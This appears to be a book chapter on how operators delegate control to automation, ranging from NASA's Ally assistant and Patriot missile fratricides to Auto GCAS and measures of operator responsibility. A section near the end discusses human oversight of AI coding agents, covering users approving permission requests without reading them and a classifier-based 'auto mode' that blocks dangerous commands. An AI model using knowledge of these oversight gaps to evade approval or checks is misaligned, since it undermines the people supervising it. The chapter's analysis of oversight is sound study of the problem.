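The operator's associate allows a more direct comparison between delegating to a computer and to a person. *Operator Function Modeling* (Mitchell, 1990) describes how a group at Georgia Tech built it and tested it in a simulation of a NASA control centre. The centre handled data from 16 satellites and the Space Shuttle, up to five at a time. An automatic schedule assigned the equipment, but it could be 12 hours out of date and might assign a machine that had broken down. The operator then had to find a replacement quickly, because each contact with a spacecraft lasted only about ten minutes.

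The group began with OFMspert, a program designed to infer what the operator was doing. Its model divided the job into functions, smaller tasks, and single actions such as calling up a display. When the operator did something, OFMspert linked the action to every current task it might serve, then used later events to narrow the possibilities.

The researchers compared OFMspert's interpretations with those of an expert who studied 30 hours of records, and with what two operators said they were doing as they worked. In both comparisons, OFMspert correctly interpreted every command to set up equipment for a spacecraft, but only 17% to 33% of requests to see the display of pending events. Many of its mistakes occurred because the model did not cover planning and browsing.

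Ally was OFMspert with the ability to act. The operator delegated work by clicking buttons and choosing from menus, and could hand over as much of a job as seemed useful. If someone asked for an unscheduled contact with a satellite, the operator could have Ally:

- list the equipment needed
- work out whether the contact was possible
- send the answer
- do all of this and set up the equipment

Ally did only what the operator had delegated, but it offered to do the next step. For example, if an operator asked it to find a replacement for a failed computer, Ally would name a free one and offer to make the swap. The operator could accept the offer or make the swap by hand. An "Interrupt" button stopped any task in progress.

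Ally also looked for faults in the data without being asked, and reminded the operator about overlooked requests. If the operator declined its help, it didn't repeat the reminder, because the designers didn't want it to nag. It never replaced equipment without an order, so it acted as a monitor when finding faults and as a servant when fixing them.

Ten Air Force cadets ran the simulated centre both with a human assistant and with Ally. Their performance did not differ significantly on 14 of 16 measures. They did better with Ally on the other two, the time to deal with one kind of software failure and the number of correct answers to unscheduled requests. But Mitchell counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in ten, so with 16 measures, one or two such differences would be expected even if the assistants were equally good. The experiment suggests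 that Ally was a workable substitute for a person, although ten cadets are too few to show that the two were equal. It did not measure how much better an operator does with Ally than alone.

Ally was bad at planning and could report that a request was impossible when waiting 30 seconds would have made it possible. The cadets knew this, so they regularly checked its answers and got more of them right. Similarly, those who did best with Ally planned for schedule conflicts themselves, because Ally could not predict them. Unlike the pilots who missed unexpected actions, the cadets knew what kind of mistake to look for. Designers may therefore help operators more by describing a servant's particular weaknesses than by giving a general warning that it can fail.

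In questionnaires, the cadets rated Ally as more efficient and the human assistant as more natural. The operator could remove a wrong diagnosis from Ally's list of suspected failures but had little opportunity to discuss it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Supervisory Control*, a set of slides from the Georgia Tech project, lists work in progress on better ways to correct such diagnoses.

### Calling plays

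Ally's menus were specific to one control centre. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposes a more general method, based on a sports team's playbook. A team practises named plays, so its captain can call a complicated manoeuvre in a word or two and adjust it when needed. Similarly, an operator and a computer can share a set of named tasks, each divided into smaller tasks. The researchers built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

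In Miller's example, sending an aircraft to photograph a target is a single play, "Overfly target". Each part may have alternatives, such as launching an aircraft or requisitioning one already flying. The operator can call the whole play and let the computer work out the details, order one part at a time, or specify every point on the route. The operator can also set limits that the computer's plan must stay within.

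In the reactor, "controlled cooldown" could be a play that includes the pump, the valve and the feed. The operator could call it in a few seconds and add the limit on cooling water. Giving more detailed orders or reviewing the computer's plan takes longer, but gives the operator a better idea of what will happen. A short order leaves more of the action unstated, so an operator who has forgotten that the play cuts the feed may miss that step, as Olson and Sarter's pilots missed the extra actions.

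*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested a simple playbook in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants directed up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents by using plays, setting the robots' routes by hand, or both.

In the first experiment, the playbook helped participants win more often and finish sooner when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although this slightly increased their workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how much choice they gave the operator. The flexible interfaces produced better results with four robots, but not with eight robots.

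This is probably because deciding how to give an order also takes work. With eight robots to direct, participants may have had too little time to make good use of the choice. A reactor operator with six minutes left could have the same difficulty, and might do better with one well-practised play. But a fixed play may not suit the fault. If the second cooling pump is out for repair, a cooldown play that begins by starting it is useless, and the operator must go back to giving detailed orders, probably with less practice than before the playbook was introduced.

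## The agent: acting without prior approval

An agent would cool the overheating reactor even if the operator had left the room. The drawback is that it can also act on a mistake without anyone's approval.

### The loop and the veto window

An agent runs a complete control loop. In the reactor, it reads a temperature of 184 °C, calculates that the relief valve will open in eight minutes, opens the cooling valve, and reads the temperature again to decide whether to open the cooling valve further.

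Under management by exception, the operator can stop the action before it starts. If the agent acts first and reports afterwards, the operator can only try to reverse the action. If it reports nothing, the operator may not find out that it has acted until they notice the valve's position or the next unit runs short of cooling water.

A veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it. Suppose the agent announces at 184 °C that it will open the cooling valve in 60 seconds. The operator is busy with another unit and takes 40 seconds to notice the message, then another 50 to check a second thermometer and find that the first has drifted. By then the valve has been open for 30 seconds. The designer intended level 6 of the ten levels, where the operator can veto an action before it happens, but in practice the system works at level 7, where the agent acts and the operator finds out afterwards.

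The veto window has to be longer than the operator's thinking time, but short enough for the action to work:

time to notice and judge < veto window < time to the deadline − time the action needs

If the reactor really is overheating, the relief valve will open eight minutes after the temperature reaches 184 °C. If the extra cooling needs three minutes to take effect, any window between 90 seconds and five minutes would work, so the 60-second limit was an avoidable mistake. But if the temperature were rising by 20 °C a minute, the valve would open after 48 seconds, and no window could give this operator enough time to respond.

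Designing for the operator's usual speed is not enough. Someone who normally needs 90 seconds may need four minutes when several alarms sound at once. The agent is also more likely then to meet a situation its designer did not foresee.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. It adds that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

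### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and aircraft in which automation does the routine work and a person takes over when it fails. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to monitor its work, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The computer can apply its rules faster than the operator, and to more variables at once, so the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. That is a weak check if engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

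Operators also have trouble staying alert. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Automatic alarms can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Some plants make operators keep a written log so that they look at the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

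Taking over by hand is also difficult. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent months watching an automatic system may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong by the time they take over.

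Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Some who ran plants by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. If the reactor's agent fails at 192 °C and hands over control, the operator has four minutes to gain that understanding.

Bainbridge was also concerned that the next generation of operators would lack the manual skills of the first, who had run the plants by hand before supervising automated ones. The remedies in the paper include a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automation that fails obviously instead of gradually. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators hardly ever have to intervene.

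At one plant that Bainbridge knew of, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. This would have kept the operators in practice, though managers may have seen it as indiscipline.

The paper is an argument built on earlier studies, not a new experiment, and "impossible" is too strong for some agents. An operator can see that a reactor is staying at 180 °C without following every decision that keeps it there. The difficulty is much worse when the result of a bad decision appears only after it is too late to correct. (Later experiments have measured how well people return to manual control.)

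### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, can be a servant or an agent. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account of the system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and was the lead author of the 2005 Army report on air defence.

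Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

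Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to handle every step of an interception, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army gained great confidence in this mode, and went on to use less experienced crews and train them less. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but it had little effect.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over northern Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The next day, another battery targeted an American F-16, whose pilot disabled the battery's radar with a missile. A week and a half later, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot. Hawley counts only 11 missile engagements by Patriot in the war, including the two that destroyed the Tornado and the F/A-18. The dates and deaths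 come from an account in War on the Rocks.

Before the last shooting, commanders had tried to add a safeguard. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before each launch. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

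The standby rule was meant to turn an agent back into a servant. But the person giving the order approved the launchers' readiness, not a shot at a particular target. The order's effect also depended on a mode that the director had forgotten or did not know about. This was a mode error, like the one that led to the A320 crash near Strasbourg.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The rules already required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined it. In Hawley's experience, developers and users thought they had met the requirement if someone was sitting at the console. Hawley argues that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, even if the crew has a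 button to stop it.

War on the Rocks reports that the batteries switched to manual engagement after the pilot's death, and that the shootings of friendly aircraft ended. This is weak evidence that manual approval made Patriot more accurate because, according to Hawley, the Air Force took over the authority to fire and Patriot launched nothing more during the war. Getting permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile, so the change also removed much of the protection Patriot was there to provide, though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

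Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because a crew could not approve every shot in a mass missile attack, but recommends that crews accept that the system makes mistakes, learn from experience when to trust it, and train on hard cases instead of rote drills. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on their doctrine and training.

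### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft have an agent with a much better record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or blacked out from hard turns. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and gives control back to the pilot.

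The case for an agent here is that the pilot may be unable to act at all. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which do not help an unconscious pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, add that warnings can be false and that a disoriented pilot may respond to a real one with the wrong manoeuvre.

The designers ranked their goals in an unexpected order:

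1. Do no harm to the pilot or aircraft.
2. Do not get in the pilot's way.
3. Avoid the collision.

Preventing crashes is the last priority of a ground collision avoidance system, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project describes a version it is developing for civilian aircraft. If the software cannot confirm that the sensors are giving the aircraft's true attitude, it switches itself off so that it does not steer a safe aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing unless a collision is imminent, because pilots turn off systems that keep interfering.

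To find out when pilots would accept help, the Auto GCAS team had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The "nuisance budget" was the team's name for the time between that limit and the last moment at which a full-strength pull-up would clear the ground. If pilots are comfortable until two seconds before that last moment, the system has those two seconds in which to act. This works like a veto window in reverse, because the pilot has every chance to act first and the agent takes over only when a pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up.

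The results have been good. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots, including a student who had blacked out, and 12 F-16s after it entered service in late 2014. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s had no accidents of this kind in the more than eight years since its installation. This accident record is stronger evidence than the count of saves because it would also include any crashes the system failed to prevent. The US Navy is due to start installing the system on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

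Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. Avoiding false alarms mattered most to their trust. The pilots also liked the familiar manoeuvre and a pair of arrows on the display that move together as the system gets closer to acting. But the researchers warn that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

Auto GCAS has an easier job than Patriot because the ground does not move and does not have to be identified as friendly or hostile. An unnecessary pull-up is usually a nuisance, while an unnecessary missile launch may kill someone. The pilot can override Auto GCAS, but its safety does not depend on the pilot watching it, so it avoids most of the difficulty Bainbridge described.

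Adapting the same idea to other aircraft takes more work. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version for light aircraft in more than 60,000 simulated situations, and it protected the aircraft in 98.5% of them. When they checked it against records of more than 8,000 real flights, they found that it would have intervened unnecessarily on over 30% of them, mostly around airports, where pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. Pilots would probably switch off a system that took over needlessly that often.

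### Who releases the weapon

Patriot and Auto GCAS differ in too many ways to show what happens when a person loses one particular decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested this more directly with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots steered along a path, corrected lights and gauges that went out of range, and attacked targets on the ground. In some trials, they did all three jobs by hand. In one trial, the computer was a servant that found and identified the targets but left the pilot to release the weapon. In another, it was an agent that released the weapon too.

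The pilots steered most accurately when the computer did all the targeting, less accurately when they released the weapon themselves, and least accurately when they did everything by hand. Giving the computer the release decision as well left the pilots with one less task but slowed their average response to the lights and gauges from 3.28 to 3.81 seconds.

Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release, but the experiment gives only modest support for this. The gain was half a second, there were only 12 pilots, and neither kind of automation significantly changed how fast they responded to the gauges compared with full manual control. Pilots treat steering as their main job, and they steered better under full automation. They also knew that after the fully automatic trial they would have to say how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, and keeping count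 may have slowed them down.

The experiment also does not show that pilots would stop a bad shot. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial, and the pilots almost always noticed. But the trials lasted only six minutes, with about one target a minute. A Patriot crew might wait all day for a target, and in an email after the 2003 shootings, an Army general asked how to keep a crew vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom before one minute of panic.

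### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If an agent acts without prior approval, an obvious safeguard is to show the operator what it is doing and why, which researchers call transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three experiments that tested transparency with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator.

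In the first two experiments, the automation consisted of individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that prevent unsafe combinations of settings. Showing the crews what this automation was doing improved their performance. In the third, the automation took control of the plant and carried out procedures. It had its own displays to show its activity, but these did not improve the crews' performance.

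The abstract does not explain the difference. One possibility is that a component's automation is easy to show in a single picture. If an interlock is holding a valve shut, a mark beside the valve can show why it will not open. But when an agent is working through a procedure, the operator needs to know which steps it has finished, what it will do next, and whether the procedure still suits the plant. Following this could take nearly as much attention as doing the work. The third experiment also used a different kind of display, so the crews may have had trouble with the display itself.

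Skraaning and Jamieson reasonably advise caution about assuming that transparency will work for agents, but their result does not show that operators are better off without the information. In the reactor, an operator who saw the message "cooling valve opened to 60% because temperature passed 184 °C" would at least know which thermometer to check, though they would not have more time.

### How people supervise AI agents

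AI coding agents provide evidence from ordinary work on a scale that no simulator can match. They run commands on the user's computer, and most let the user decide how much to approve. The same program is a servant if it requests approval before every command and an agent if the user turns those requests off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of developers used AI agents in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

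*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, examined millions of interactions with the company's models. Some came from its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. According to Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. It also reports that the experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

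This looks like a move from management by consent to management by exception. Whether experienced users step in soon enough depends on what has gone wrong. A developer has plenty of time to stop an agent that is spending an hour on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes files may finish in less than a second.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and their answers fit this distinction. Fifty-seven percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, usually because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a bad approach (54%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

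Approving each action in advance should catch the fast mistakes if people read what they approve, but many do not. In the same survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's finished code (61%) than among the rest (67%). Those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when the agent did ask for approval. These answers are self-reported and the sample was not representative, but interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) give believable reasons for the behavior. One person stopped paying much attention once the requests became familiar, and another approved them in a rush to finish the work.

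Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review them. In a better test, the company replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

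Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers get more done when the agent does not stop to ask. The testers were also working in a test environment, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Still, the gap is very large. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. If the checking program blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

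Agents that ask for approval less often are still not easy to supervise. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Only 20% kept or checked records of what their agents had done. The rest may find it hard to reconstruct what an agent did without asking.

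People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks about something larger. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plans were probably rejected as a matter of taste, since a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. But reading one plan before work starts is also easier than judging the hundredth command of the afternoon. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers begin supervising while setting up the agent and planning the work.

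The reactor's operator could likewise spend half an hour on a quiet shift deciding when the agent may open the cooling valve, how much water it may take from the next unit, and which two thermometers must agree first. An agent working within those limits would have left the valve shut when one thermometer drifted, and the operator would not have needed to veto it within 60 seconds.

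## How each role changes the operator's responsibility

The operator's responsibility for the same damage depends on the aid's role. Suppose the reactor's thermometer drifts and reads 188 °C when the true temperature is a normal 175 °C. The cooling valve opens, the next unit runs short of water, and a batch of its product spoils. The valve may have opened because the operator took a consultant's advice, believed a monitor's warning or approved a servant's proposal, or because an agent acted while the operator was busy elsewhere.

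### Duty, influence and account

People use "responsible" in at least three senses. Operators have a duty if their job includes a task, such as keeping a reactor below 200 °C. They have causal influence if what they do changes the outcome. They are accountable if others can require them to explain and justify what happened, and perhaps punish them for it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, call the duty "role responsibility" and the influence "causal responsibility". *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, separates duty from accountability. A personnel officer has the task of selecting qualified people, and may also have to defend the selection to someone else.

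In manual control, the operator usually has duty, influence and accountability together. A driver has a duty to keep to the speed limit, controls the car's speed, and pays the fine for speeding. Automation can reduce the operator's influence without reducing their duty or accountability.

| Role | Operator's duty | Operator's causal influence | What the operator may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
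| Consultant | Notice the problem, ask, judge the answer and act | High, unless the operator nearly always follows the advice | Taking bad advice, rejecting good advice or failing to ask |
| Monitor | Respond to warnings, and usually still watch for what the monitor misses | High, unless the operator responds to every warning in the same way | Ignoring a real warning or acting on a false one |
| Servant | Give the order or judge the proposal, then check the result | High for an order; close to none for approval by habit | Whatever they ordered or approved |
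| Agent | Set limits in advance, watch, and stop it if necessary | None over an action they had no chance to stop; some through limits and vetoes | Failing to step in, even if there was little time |

The causal column has the most qualifications because a role sets only an upper limit on the operator's influence. An operator who approves everything a servant proposes affects the valve no more than one who supervises an agent and never uses the veto.

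### Measuring the operator's influence

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on causal influence. Their measure uses entropy, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that always turns out the same way has an entropy of zero. The general formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

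Z is the action finally carried out. The Y terms are the automation's measurements, its analysis of them and the action it selected. The top line is therefore the uncertainty about Z that remains once the Y terms are known. Douer and Meyer attribute this remaining uncertainty to the person. The result ranges from 0, when the automation fully determines the action, to 1, when the action is independent of the automation.

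For an aid that gives one of two verdicts, Y, and leaves the choice of action, X, to the operator, the formula reduces to

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Suppose an operator works through 100 simulated situations with an aid that recommends cooling in half of them:

| | Operator cools | Operator does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid recommends cooling | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Aid recommends no action | 5 | 45 | 50 |
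| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The operator cools half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit, and H(Y) is also 1 bit. The four combinations of X and Y have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so H(X, Y) = −Σ p log₂ p ≈ 1.47 bits. The operator's share is (1.47 − 1) / 1, or about 47%.

The share is this large, even though the operator agreed with the aid 90 times out of 100, because entropy rises steeply with the first few departures from a rule. If the operator followed the aid 99 times out of 100, the share would be about 8%, and if they always followed it, it would be zero.

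The measure does not show whether the operator's influence was beneficial. An operator who overrules the aid at random can score as high as one who overrules it only when it is wrong. An operator who always does the opposite of what the aid recommends scores zero, because the aid's output still predicts every action. If the aid makes no mistakes during the period, an operator who carefully checks and accepts every recommendation also scores zero, even though they might have stopped a bad one. The number is best read as the operator's usual contribution, and it is a poor guide to their ability to intervene in an unusual case.

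Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon system in which the operator and the machine each classify objects as targets or harmless. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, and wants the same results as its designers. The operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity (the d′ of signal detection theory) is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when it is three times the operator's. The share rises if the designers weigh mistakes very differently from the operator, because the operator then has a reason to distrust even an accurate machine.

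A formula for the operator's share of responsibility can give the same result whether the machine waits for approval or acts unless stopped, because the operator has the same information and the final say in both cases. In some cases, then, the operator would have the same share of responsibility whether the aid is a servant or an agent. However, the formula does not account for time. An operator who needs 90 seconds to check a thermometer has no effective say in a 60-second veto window.

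### Calculated, measured and felt influence

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the formula predicts. Sixty students played a factory inspector who decided from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped, and an aid classified each item with a red or green light. By changing the overlap, the researchers made each student either a poor judge (a d′ of 1) or a good one (2.3). Each student worked with both a poor aid and a good one, whose d′ values were also 1 and 2.3. The students then rated how much they had contributed to the decisions.

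| Student | Aid | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The formula put the four combinations in the right order, but it was badly wrong about poor judges with a good aid. These judges should have relied almost entirely on the aid's light, but they gave their own judgment almost half the weight. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, lower than the aid's alone, so they would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the aid.

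A second experiment gave 30 students who were poor judges two aids that were equally sensitive but had different thresholds. The first was set to give mistakes the same weight as the students did. The second caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of good ones. The students' calculated share of responsibility was 12% with the first aid and 73% with the second, and their measured share was 43% and 85%. They also rated their own contribution higher with the second aid, at 4.2 compared with 2.3. In both experiments, these ratings depended more on how good the students thought the aid was than on how much they had influenced the decisions.

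The questions were about contribution, such as whether the student could have done as well without the aid, not guilt, and misjudging a rectangle harmed nobody. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying guilt over harm. Its 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system had greyed out none, two, four or five of them as unsafe. Participants could also reject every option. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

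People with only one available action felt less morally responsible than those with more, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one option also made better decisions in the first nine rounds, but cutting the list to four or two brought no detectable improvement. This is a problem for designers of a servant that proposes one action and waits for approval, because the arrangement that improved decisions also made people feel less responsible for the result. Adding a second, useless option might restore that feeling, but Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices because they give the overseer no more control.

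### Blame in a cheese factory

An operator who feels little responsibility can still be held to account. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the researchers' formula to an Israeli dairy. A sensor in each of its 30 milk tanks alerts the control room when the tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator believes the alert and flushes the tank, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. An operator who doubts an alert can leave the room for 15 minutes, climb the tank and look inside, but this costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right.

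About 99.98% of the alerts are true. Operators can try to remember when they last filled a tank, and they estimated that they would be right nine times in ten. Even if an operator remembers the tank as full after an alert, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Flushing it then has an expected loss of about 11 shekels, compared with nearly 750 for checking it. The cheapest policy is always to obey the alert, so an operator who follows it has a calculated share of responsibility of zero.

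The researchers then described a false alert to five people at the dairy. In the story, the operator flushed a tank that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier, and the plant lost 10,000 shekels. The dairy's own control-room operator thought the action was mostly correct and the operator's responsibility was low. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held the operator fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed. In another story, the operator went to check, and the alert turned out to be true. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker also held the operator responsible for the delay this caused.

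Five people are too few to generalize from, but the two stories show how an operator can be blamed both for trusting a monitor and for doubting it. The managers were partly right about the first story, because the supervisor knew that the tank was full and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation compares flushing with a 15-minute inspection and leaves out the phone call, which would have been much quicker than an inspection. It also describes the average alert, while the managers were judging a particular one.

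In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) later proposed two measures of an operator's responsibility for a single event. The first compares what the operator should have believed, given all the evidence, with what they would have believed from the machine's data alone and from their own data alone. The closer the belief based on all the evidence is to the machine-only belief, the smaller the operator's share. The second rates how reasonable the operator's action was, compared with the best one available on the same information. If the machine both decided and acted, as when a car brakes by itself, the person's share is zero. An investigator could use these measures to distinguish an operator who acted sensibly on bad data from one who ignored good data. The investigator would still have to estimate the probabilities and the value of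 each outcome, and people who disagree about the blame may also disagree about those estimates.

### Operators as crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument measured the level of cooling water directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks with the recurring filter fault that set off the accident. Within two weeks, the Los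 Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission recognised the wider problems but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

The rules for approving equipment can also shift blame toward the operator. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly under certification rules if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

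Some operators do fail in a duty they could have carried out. Elish discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was inattentive, but Uber had given one person the kind of long, uneventful watch that Bainbridge considered beyond human ability.

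The public seems to make little allowance for a driver's reduced ability to take over from automation. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 people a story about a car that drove itself for a long time, then suddenly told its driver to take over. The driver failed to do so and crashed. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver, and the car about 65 points less. They understood that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame the driver less for it. Whether the driver had been reading the news or daydreaming made no significant difference. Participants may have been judging whether the driver had met the duty to watch the road, rather than whether the driver was able to avoid the crash.

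*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, offers evidence for that reading. In three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, the human or the machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. This counts against a general bias towards blaming the human, but it is compatible with Elish's argument, because a designer can write a norm that the operator is almost bound to break, such as "stay alert at all times".

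In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor of a fully autonomous system less responsible than the supervisor of a supervised one, and held the other people and organisations connected with it more responsible. The hardest position may therefore be an intermediate one, where the operator can veto or approve the machine's actions but has little time or information to decide.

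### The designer as a third decision maker

The designer is the third decision maker in Rasmussen and Goodstein's account. When a drifting thermometer opens the reactor's cooling valve, the designer has already decided how many thermometers the reactor needs and whether two must agree before the valve opens. These decisions are stored in the equipment, the procedures and the operators' training, and often remain in force after the designer has moved to another job.

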